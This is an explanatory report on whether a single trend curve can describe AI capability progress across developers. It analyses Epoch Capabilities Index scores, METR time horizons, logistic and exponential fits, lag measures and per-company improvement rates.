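# Whether one curve can describe AI progress across developers and regions

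## What would it mean for one curve to describe AI progress?

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly rely on trend extrapolation. A researcher plots a measure of AI against the date, fits a line or curve, and extends it a year or five years ahead. The measure is usually a world record or a world total, such as the best test score that any company's model has reached or the number of people worldwide who use such models. But many decisions depend on progress in one company or country, which the world's curve may not describe. Whether it does depends on what "one curve" means and, less obviously, on the scale of the vertical axis.

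### Capability and use

"AI progress" covers both capability, which is what a model can do, and use, which is how many people or firms have adopted such models. The two can diverge, since a country with no AI developers can still use foreign models heavily.

For capability, each point on the chart is a model with a developer and a release date. Forecasters draw a straight line if the vertical axis is a capability index, which gives each model one number estimated from its results on many tests. They draw an exponential, a curve that doubles at regular intervals, if the axis is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. For use, they draw an adoption curve, the share of people or firms using a technology over time. A share cannot pass 100%, so an adoption curve has to bend, and the standard choice is the logistic or S-shaped curve:

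y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens out. The date t₀ is the midpoint, where the curve stands at half its ceiling and climbs fastest, and r sets the speed. Long before t₀ the curve is almost exactly an exponential, so the ceiling is hard to estimate early. With only the left-hand side to go on, tiny differences in the data points produce very different ceilings. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the running record of results from the Berkeley research non-profit METR, gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to METR's own data.

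In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models released up to November 2025. The curve's midpoint fell on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its midpoint, so the fit capped the time horizon at twice that month's level, or a few hours. Ge and colleagues offered the curve to demonstrate how fragile such forecasts are, not as a forecast of their own, and later evidence supports their point. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is well above the curve's ceiling.

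### Four meanings of "one curve"

Write y_i(t) for the level that developer or country i has reached by date t. The least demanding meaning of "one curve" is the frontier, the best score reached by any developer's released model:

F(t) = max over i of y_i(t)

This curve tracks the record score over time rather than any one developer's progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, lists the record-holders on its capability index. OpenAI's o1 held the record in December 2024 with 142.7, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro took it at the end of March 2025 with 144.6, and OpenAI's o3 took it back in mid-April with 147.1. A line through those points combines the work of two companies, and it would look the same if a third company had made no progress over that period.

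A far stronger claim is that everyone follows the same curve with a different delay:

y_i(t) = f(t − d_i)

Every follower then passes through the same levels as the leader at the same speed, d_i months late. If this were true, forecasting a follower's next d_i months would need no extrapolation, because the leader's record would already show the levels the follower will reach.

One can also keep the shape and let the parameters vary:

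y_i(t) = f(t; θ_i)

Here θ_i stands for the numbers that define the curve, such as a starting level and a slope for a straight line, or a ceiling, a speed and a midpoint for a logistic curve. For example, all countries might adopt AI along S-curves, with one levelling off at 80% of firms and another at 40%. Under this reading, a follower's delay is no longer fixed. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year and a follower that starts level with it gains 10. After one year the follower is 4 points behind, or about three and a half months of the leader's progress. After two years it is 8 points behind, or about seven months.

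Last, each developer or country may simply have a curve of its own:

y_i(t) = f_i(t)

If each developer has its own curve, nothing about one curve helps to predict another. This description would fit any data, so it explains nothing, and each forecast has to rely on the few data points from one developer. Statisticians often compromise by using partial pooling, which lets each curve differ but pulls the estimates towards the group average.

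A common curve with delays is a special case of a common shape, and a common shape is a special case of separate curves. The frontier exists in all three cases, so even a perfectly straight frontier trend (the line fitted only to record-setting models) is no evidence that individual developers follow it.

### From many tests to one number

Comparing y_i(t) across developers and years requires a scale that covers them all, and no single test provides one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that any early language model would score zero on FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) of very hard mathematics, however much better it was than its predecessor. On WinoGrande, an old and easy benchmark, o1 and o3 would both score near the top.

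Educational testers have the same problem with pupils who sit different exams, and their answer is item response theory (IRT). In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each test-taker has an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) writes the chance of a correct answer as

P(correct) = σ(θ − b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

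The function σ is the logistic curve again, with a ceiling of 1 and ability minus difficulty in place of time. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and 88% when it is two units higher.

Statisticians can't observe θ or b directly, so they look for the abilities and difficulties that best account for a grid of right and wrong answers. Suppose model A gets 73% on question set X, model B gets 50% on X, and B also gets 73% on a set Y that A never attempted. Then A is one unit above B in ability, and Y is one unit easier than X, so A should get about 88% on Y. The estimates therefore stay on a common scale when models answer different questions, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) relies on this property to build short tests. Its version of IRT adds a discrimination parameter, which multiplies θ − b and determines how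 sharply the chance of success changes around the difficulty level.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this machinery to whole benchmarks in place of single questions. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b its slope. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two of the benchmarks, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI. Epoch estimates all the parameters together with a Bayesian method, which yields a range of plausible values for each model, and admits a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index counts 41 benchmarks.

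Epoch fits the index using only scores, not release dates, developers or computing power. The method therefore doesn't build in a straight-line rise over time or parallel movement between developers, if either appears.

Epoch's index rests on the assumption that one number per model is enough, which Ho and colleagues say plainly is false but defend as the simplest thing to try. Even so, on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the single number accounts on average for 71% of the variation. But the errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and fall short on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. This is a small problem for tracking the frontier but a larger one for comparing developers, because a company that concentrates on coding will rank higher or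 lower depending on how many coding tests the index includes. Averaging over whole benchmarks is also somewhat arbitrary. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect make the fit count it twice.

### The time horizon

METR's time horizon uses nearly the same formula but takes difficulty from outside. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had skilled professionals work through software tasks against the clock, and rated each task by the geometric mean of the successful times. (Where no usable time existed, they estimated one.) They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted, for each model,

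P(success) = σ(β (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and β and h are fitted for each model. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The original study had 170 tasks, ranging from a one-second choice between files to 30-hour jobs. Its horizons ranged from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for o3.

A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds on about half of its attempts at tasks that take people two hours. The model itself may need much less time, since METR says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results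 on the rest. Horizons for 80% success are four to six times shorter than those for 50%.

Time horizons also depend on which people METR times. On a few tasks from METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If METR had timed insiders on every task, every horizon would be much shorter. But if contractors took longer than insiders by the same factor on every task, the doubling time would not change, because every horizon would be divided by the same number.

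### How much of the scale is a choice

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that IRT scales have no natural zero or unit, so whoever builds one must set both by convention. Adding the same constant to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65, but its score on the published index is 150 because Epoch rescaled the index to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Rescaling does preserve the ratios between gaps in scores, just as a temperature rise that is twice another in Celsius is also twice as large in Fahrenheit.

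Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This assumes that the logistic function correctly relates capability to score on every benchmark. In the Rasch formula, going from 50% to 73% and going from 88% to 95% each count as one unit only because of the logistic function's shape. A different S-shaped function might fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently.

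Whether AI progress is exponential depends on the unit used to measure it, as the two leading scales show. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in a straight line with their capability score (R² = 0.85), and Epoch says that when it launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. The same run of models can therefore form a straight line on a chart of capability scores and an exponential curve on a chart of time horizons.

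Equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty, even though human time looks like a firmer unit. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the curve's shape from the data, requiring only that it never fall. Their curve is close to straight over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is thus much easier for an AI model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. Their version predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all twelve of their measures, with the largest gains for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The distortion seems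 limited to part of the curve, since their plot of the models' underlying abilities, suitably rescaled, was almost identical to METR's.

Measuring the gap as a delay in months avoids much of this difficulty. Rescaling the vertical axis does not change the date when the leader was at the follower's current level, as long as the models stay in the same order. In symbols, if y_i(t) = f(t − d_i), then g(y_i(t)) = g(f(t − d_i)) for any increasing function g, with the same d_i. The choice of tests still matters, because it determines which models count as equal.

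### Lag and gap in points

A model's lag is the number of months since the frontier was at that model's current level. The gap in points is the difference between two scores on the same date. People use the two measures interchangeably, but the measures can give opposite impressions.

If the frontier gains b points a year and a follower trails it by d years, the gap is b × d. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (trained to work through a problem step by step before answering) appeared, and that non-reasoning models gain 6 a year. A steady six-month lag is a gap of 7 points at the faster rate and 3 at the slower one. The table follows an imaginary frontier that switches from the slower rate to the faster one when it reaches 130, with a follower exactly six months behind.

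| Months since the frontier sped up | Frontier | Follower | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 127 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 133.5 | 128.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 137 | 130 | 7 | 6 |
| 12 | 144 | 137 | 7 | 6 |

The gap widens from 3 points to 7 over half a year, even though the follower's lag in time stays the same. If the gap had stayed at 3 points, the lag would have dropped to about two and a half months, but the point gap alone would not have shown that the follower was catching up.

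A bend like this one also makes a delay testable. On a perfectly straight trend, a follower six months late and a follower permanently 3 points worse would follow the same line, so no amount of data could distinguish them. When the frontier speeds up, the late follower speeds up six months afterwards, while the one with a fixed 3-point gap speeds up immediately.

If one country follows another's adoption curve with a constant delay, the gap in adoption between them widens and then narrows, even though the delay never changes. For example, if two countries follow the same logistic curve to 100% adoption, with a growth rate of r = 1 per year, and the second is two years behind, the gap is 4 percentage points three years before the leader's midpoint. It is 46 points one year after the midpoint and 4 points again five years after it.

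Converting scores into months is also difficult, partly because the frontier moves in jumps. A hypothetical model released on 1 June 2025 with an ECI of 143 would be two months behind the frontier, because the record first passed 143 on 31 March, with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the frontier is instead drawn as a straight line from o1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, it crossed 143 in early January, and the lag is nearly five months. The scores are uncertain too. Epoch's 90% interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro runs from 142.6 to 147.3, which is equivalent to four months of frontier progress at 14 points a year.

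## How well does one trend fit the best models?

The strongest evidence for a single curve is the trend among frontier models. The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen in an almost straight line since September 2024. Epoch AI fitted a line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record between then and June 2026, from OpenAI's o1-mini to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The line rises 14 points a year, and all 13 models are within 2.2 points of it, which is less than two months of progress.

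The line would also have been useful for forecasting. A line fitted to only the first six of those models, ending with GPT-5 in August 2025, has the same slope. Extended by ten months, it reaches 162.0 on the day in June 2026 when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. This comparison makes the line look a little better than it should, because Epoch re-estimates old scores as new test results come in, and a forecaster in August 2025 would have had slightly different numbers. The result is still impressive for a method that uses only dates and past records.

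No model in Epoch's data, which run to mid-August 2026, beat Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 5 came closest, with 161.6 in July, when the line was at 163.7. This gap is not yet a sign of a slowdown, because the record stays the same between releases while the line keeps rising, and the best models have recovered from a similar gap before. GPT-5 Pro was 2.2 points below the line in October 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro was back on it in December. The line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176 for a model that sets a record on that date. Epoch AI calculated the interval by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and adding the usual scatter of models around it. The width of the interval is equivalent to about eight and a half months of progress.

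Non-reasoning models followed a slower and less regular trend, gaining 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. GPT-4 was about 3 points above the trend line, and Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4's score a year later, was nearly 3 points below it. Each gap equals five or six months of progress at the slower rate.

### METR's doubling times

The growth rate of METR's time horizons depends heavily on where the fit starts. METR (2026) published new estimates in January 2026, when it moved from its original 170 tasks to a set of 228. The last column of the table shows what each rate implies for a model with a two-hour horizon.

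| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Two-hour horizon becomes, after a year (new tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 7 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 14 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 35 hours |

Excluding the older models from the sample always shortens the doubling time. If one exponential had held since 2019, the starting date would make no difference beyond noise. In a note for METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors estimated that the increase over the nine months to January 2026 was about sixfold. That is a doubling every three and a half months, so the faster rate was the better guide to 2025.

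The table also shows how much the choice of tasks matters. Over the period since 2023, changing the tasks cut the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131, with much the same models. The trend line became steeper because METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4, near the start of the period, fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5, near the end, rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It also had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

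A later correction works in the other direction. In March 2026, METR (2026) fixed a mistake in the regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that keeps parameters away from extreme values. The fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less, so the doubling times in the January table are slightly too short. A 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress at the fastest rate in the table. The uncertainty about any single model is much larger. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, a range equal to six months of progress at the same rate.

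The bigger problem is that the tests are nearly too easy to measure the best models. In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described even the expanded set of tasks as "now nearly saturated". When it added the 16-hour warning in May, its chart had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. METR's data are therefore good evidence about growth up to early 2026 but weak evidence about later growth, for which the ECI is the better series.

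### One line or two?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most systematic attempt to choose between curves. It judged them by how well they predicted rather than how closely they fit, since a flexible enough curve will fit any past data. The eight candidates included a single straight line, a line with one bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several curves that accelerate smoothly. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

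The test for the ECI began with models released up to June 2024. Epoch fitted all eight curves to those models, measured how far each curve's predictions were from the later releases, then added one more model to the training data and repeated the process. The main score was the typical error (the root mean square) over the following six months. Epoch then checked whether dropping any one data point changed which curve did best.

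Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit best on three of the four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index that Epoch built from mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. A single straight line fit best on the fourth measure, an index based on the WeirdML benchmark. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't focused their training on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed a change in the trend.

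The two lines fit best, but their categories come from hindsight. Nobody forecasting in June 2024 could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because the first ones appeared in September. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not pin down a precise growth rate. The comparison is good evidence that one straight line from 2023 onwards is wrong, but it doesn't cover S-curves, because every smooth curve Epoch tested was straight or bent upwards.

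The date of the change is uncertain too. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI extended the ECI back to December 2021 and fitted two connected line segments. The best fit put the change on 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters, favoured the bent line by ratios of about 13 to 1 and 6 to 1. But when Epoch resampled the data, the 90% interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The same kind of fit to METR's time horizons put the change in October 2024 and its size at 40%.

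The April 2024 bend comes five months before the first reasoning models, which are supposed to explain it. This may be partly because the fit requires the two segments to meet. Epoch later published separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning line is steeper and starts in September 2024, almost 5 points above the non-reasoning line. Extended backwards, it crosses the non-reasoning line in February 2024. A fit that allows a bend but no jump will therefore put the bend months too early.

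One data point may also have contributed. The table behind the April estimate lists Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132.3 and a release date in May 2024, which made it the best model in the world at the time. The Epoch AI table from September 2026 lists two versions of that model. The May version scores 127.2, below GPT-4o, and the September version scores 132.7. So the older table seems to pair the September version's score with the May version's release date.

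### Testing the line on the past

Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the ECI, ran a backtest, a forecast made with only the data available at some past date. They extended the frontier trend from the start of September 2024, and it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose the least favourable date they could, because reasoning models set every later record in their data. A slight miss under those conditions would be a good result for the straight line.

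The size of the miss depends heavily on which earlier models the line includes, though. Epoch's current table has five record-holders before the first reasoning models, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A line through those five rises only 2.3 points a year and reaches 131 in August 2025. GPT-5 scored 150 that month, so the forecast would have been 19 points too low, which is well over a year of progress at the current rate. Much of this error comes from GPT-4, which was so far ahead when OpenAI released it that the record hardly moved for a year, so a line that starts there is nearly flat.

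Together with the successful forecast for June 2026, this forms a fairly clear pattern. A straight line predicts well as long as developers build models in roughly the same way, but it can fail badly when that changes. Such a change is hard to recognise as it happens. When Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of progress, their method usually detected it within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% under some conditions. On the real data, it found a bend in April 2024 with a speed-up of 1.95 times, just short of the twofold threshold they had set for an acceleration.

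### An S-curve through the same data

The opposite worry is that growth is about to level off. Ge and colleagues fitted METR's data with a logistic curve whose midpoint is June 2025. It looks far better than METR's exponential on the statistic they report, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. The typical miss is about 5 minutes for the logistic curve and 18 for the exponential.

The comparison is unfair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They tested both curves on the 15 models they had used to fit them, and the logistic curve has three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two. The choice of error measure matters even more. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for old and new models. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, so recent models dominate the total. A 10% error on a 160-minute horizon adds 256 to the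 sum of squares, while overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon by a factor of a hundred adds about 11. The logistic curve was fitted to minimise errors in minutes, so it was bound to do well on that measure.

Later models departed from it almost immediately. The newest model in the sample was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released on 19 November 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days later, and METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes, compared with 173 for OpenAI's model on the same set of tasks. The interval for the Claude estimate ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so it is weak evidence on its own. METR's 16-hour warning in May 2026 is stronger evidence. METR's own long-run exponential was also too low, since doubling every seven months from 173 minutes gives only about five hours by May 2026.

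Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which is more interesting and harder to dismiss. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here d is the release date, b is the quality of the base model, and r is the quality of its reasoning, which counts only for models trained to reason. Both b and r follow logistic curves, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their weights. The fitted midpoints are November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning.

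A series of S-curves can look like an exponential. Suppose capability is the product of k technologies, each with its own logistic curve and a later midpoint than the one before. At first every factor grows like eˣ, so the product grows like eᵏˣ. Each time a technology passes its midpoint, it stops contributing much and the growth rate falls by one step. After the last midpoint, growth stops. With a fixed list of technologies, the growth rate can therefore only fall, but METR's measured rate has risen since 2019. To speed up growth, developers have to add a new technology, as they did with reasoning. The forecast depends on whether they will find another technology of that size, which Ge and colleagues say curve-fitting can't answer.

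Their second model and METR's exponential give similar values until July 2026, then diverge. METR's tasks can no longer measure the best models reliably, so its data can't be used to tell which is more accurate. The ECI shows no plateau up to June 2026, and three of the last four record-holders are above the straight line. But a levelling-off that began in the summer would barely be visible yet.

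### The frontier is a maximum

All of these fits treat the frontier as if it were one thing that grows, but a maximum over several developers can behave differently from any one of them. Take two imaginary developers who both improve at a perfectly constant rate, with t in years:

A(t) = 100 + 10t
B(t) = 88 + 18t

Suppose developer A's best model starts at 100 points and gains 10 a year, while developer B's starts at 88 and gains 18. B catches up when 100 + 10t = 88 + 18t, which gives t = 1.5 years, with both at 115. The frontier therefore gains 10 points a year for the first 18 months and 18 points a year after that. A statistician who saw only the record scores would find a sharp acceleration at 18 months and might look for a breakthrough to explain it, although neither developer sped up.

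The maximum of several straight lines can bend upwards but never downwards. So if developers each improve at a steady rate, but at different rates from one another, the frontier will sometimes appear to accelerate but never to slow down. If the frontier does slow down, the developer in the lead must have slowed down.

Overtaking can't explain the whole break of 2024, however, because OpenAI's own best score also jumped. It rose on the ECI from 129 in August 2024, with an update of GPT-4o, to 137 in September, with o1-mini.

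The frontier also depends on the number of competitors. Suppose all developers share one trend, and their scores follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of two developers will on average be 1.7 points above the trend, and the best of ten will be 4.6 points above it. Adding eight developers therefore raises the frontier by about 3 points, even though the typical developer is no better. More frequent releases can have a similar effect on a fitted line. To guard against this, Epoch AI ran one version of its comparison on daily interpolated values, and the main conclusions held.

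Competition can also make the frontier look smoother than any developer's own record. If three companies each release one model a year, four months apart, and each model scores 14 points higher than the same company's last one, the frontier can rise in steps of less than 5 points. Customers who use only one company's models would still see a single 14-point jump each year.

### Who has held the lead

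In Epoch AI's table, 17 models have set a new record since GPT-4, but the lead has passed between companies only nine times.

| Date | New leader | Model | Points above the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 0.3 |
| April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.1 |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 6.6 |
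| March 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 2.4 |
| November 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.0 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.8 |

Some of these changes in the lead may not be real. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 (159.3 to 165.8) mostly overlaps with the interval for GPT-5.5 Pro (159.0 to 164.9), the model it displaced. The order can also change between editions of the index. Gemini 3 Pro leads the standard version of GPT-5.2 by 2 points in the table that Epoch AI used to date the 2024 break, but trails it by a fraction of a point in the September 2026 table. A different measure can produce a different leader too. xAI's Grok 4 set a record on METR's time horizon in July 2025, with 109 minutes to o3's 94, but it has never held the record on the ECI.

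Although the lead changed nine times, OpenAI held it about 80% of the time between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the start of September 2026. Anthropic held it 16% of the time and Google DeepMind 3%. OpenAI also made 10 of the 13 models behind the 14-point trend, so the trend largely reflects one company's releases.

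## Do individual developers improve at the same rate?

The frontier trend is weak evidence about companies other than OpenAI. To assess the others, one has to track each company's best score and calculate its lag behind the frontier in months and its gain in points per year. If all companies gain at the same rate, their lags should stay roughly constant.

### Months behind the frontier

Epoch AI's frontier trend is a straight line, F(t) = a + bt, so at date t a company whose best score is S has a lag of

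L(t) = t − (S − a) / b

Between releases, S stays the same, so the lag grows by a month every month. A new model then cuts the lag by about 26 days for every point it adds to S. For example, xAI's Grok 4 scored 146.9 on its release in July 2025, a level the line had reached in mid-May, so xAI was 1.7 months behind. xAI didn't beat that score until February 2026, when Grok 4.20 cut its lag from 9.1 months to 4.7.

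The table applies this conversion to Epoch AI's scores from 1 July 2025 to 13 August 2026, when the data end. Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese companies, and Mistral is French. A negative lag means the company was ahead of the line.

| Developer | Smallest lag (months) | Largest lag (months) | Lag on 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −0.4 | 6.5 | 1.7 |
| OpenAI | −1.3 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
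| Moonshot | 5.1 | 11.0 | 6.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.9 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| Alibaba | 4.1 | 10.8 | 6.8 |
| xAI | 1.7 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek | 5.7 | 12.5 | 7.9 |
| Meta | 5.9 | 18.8 | 7.9 |
| Z.ai | 7.3 | 11.9 | 10.5 |
| Mistral | 9.6 | 19.5 | 18.6 |

(Meta's and Mistral's best models of 2025 scored less than 137, where the line begins. Their lags count from 12 September 2024, when o1-mini jumped past that level.)

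Anthropic held the record in August, so its lag of 1.7 months is only the distance between the record and the line. The ranges also overlap a good deal. OpenAI's largest lag was longer than xAI's smallest, so a comparison on an arbitrary day can put two companies in the wrong order if one has just released a model and the other is about to. Much of the range reflects how often a company releases models. If a developer released one model a year, each exactly on the line, its lag would vary between 0 and 12 months even though its rate of improvement stayed constant. Comparing lags just after each release is fairer.

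Even those lags are rough, because Epoch AI revises the scores. Its older table, with data to December 2025, scored DeepSeek-V3.2 at 144.6 points. The newer table scores it at 146.5, which shortens its lag by 1.6 months.

Developers can rank in a different order on another measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic led with 1,503, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. OpenAI held the record on the ECI that same month. The top four were practically tied on Arena, since Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means winning about 53% of votes between the two.

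### Points gained per year

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (July 2026), the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 fitted a separate line to each of several companies' ECI scores. Anthropic's was the steepest, at 25 points a year, followed by Z.ai's at 16.2, OpenAI's at 14.3 and Moonshot's at 13.8. Without Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's slope fell to 18.1, still the highest of the four. Epoch had no score for that model, so scaling01 estimated one of 161, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166, by converting a result from Anthropic's own version of the index. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) gives that result as 159.2 on Anthropic's scale.

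Epoch AI's later table allows the same exercise with measured scores. Each slope below is from a straight line fitted to one company's record-setting models, meaning those released since January 2025 that beat everything the company had released before. The last column shows how much the slope changes if any one model is left out.

| Developer | Own records | Points a year | Range with one model left out |
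|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 5 | 16.4 | 15.3 to 17.9 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 15.5 | 14.0 to 17.3 |
| Moonshot | 5 | 15.5 | 13.3 to 16.3 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 14.4 | 13.1 to 15.9 |
| Alibaba | 7 | 13.3 | 11.8 to 13.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | 12.4 | 9.7 to 15.8 |
| xAI | 6 | 11.7 | 10.6 to 12.8 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 9.7 | 9.1 to 10.6 |

The OpenAI and Z.ai slopes almost match scaling01's, but the Anthropic slope is far lower. Some of the difference comes from leaving out Mythos Preview. Adding it at 161 raises Anthropic's slope from 15.5 to 17.7 points a year, partly because Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 then no longer count as company records. Starting the line at Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, also raises the slope, to 18.9 points a year even without Mythos Preview.

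Moonshot's forecast is sensitive to small revisions in a single score. scaling01 predicted that Moonshot would reach Mythos Preview's level on 23 December 2026, using a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model. Epoch later put Kimi K3 at 157.3. With that score, Moonshot's slope is 15.5 and its line reaches Mythos Preview's level of 161 in early November, about six weeks sooner. Both forecasts use the same five models, and only Kimi K3's score changed meaningfully between them.

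Meta is the extreme case. A line from Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 to Muse Spark 1.2 in August 2026 rises 17 points a year, more than any slope in the table. Without Maverick, the three remaining models gain less than 8 points a year, and neither number is a sensible estimate of how fast Meta improves.

### Testing a common slope

If all eight companies in the table improve at the same rate and differ only in how far behind they are, the best common slope is 12.9 points a year, with a typical miss (root mean square) of 1.8 points. Giving each company its own slope reduces the typical miss only to 1.6 points. If the true slopes were identical, a standard F-test gives about a one in ten chance of an improvement at least that large. So the data are compatible with a common slope but don't establish one. Adding Meta lowers the probability to about one in 25, which most statisticians would count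 as evidence for different slopes, but that result depends on Maverick. The test also treats each release as independent and ignores uncertainty in the scores.

The common slope is a little lower than the frontier's 14, as expected, because whichever company is doing best at the time sets the frontier. If the difference persisted, the typical company would fall about a month further behind the frontier each year.

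The results are more mixed for individual companies. Moonshot fits a fixed delay well, with lags of 7.2, 6.3, 7.3, 7.6 and 5.1 months just after each release. DeepSeek's lag grew from 2.2 months when it released R1 in January 2025 to 4.5, 6.0, 6.9 and 9.2 months at its next four records, which looks like a lower slope. DeepSeek then gained 6 points in less than four months and cut its lag to 7.9 months, although a forecaster in April 2026 would have had good reason to expect the lag to keep growing.

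More data would help, but slowly. The standard error of a fitted slope is

SE(b) = σ / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where σ is the scatter of scores around the line, tᵢ are the release dates and t̄ is their average. With a scatter of 2 points, about what these companies show, and a new record every three months, it takes eight records from each of two companies to tell a slope of 10 from a slope of 14 with reasonable confidence (a difference of two standard errors). Telling 12 from 14 takes twelve records each, or nearly three years. The frontier trend itself changed in 2024, and scaling01 sees a second, more debatable change in November 2025. The lines may not stay straight for long enough to measure small differences between them.

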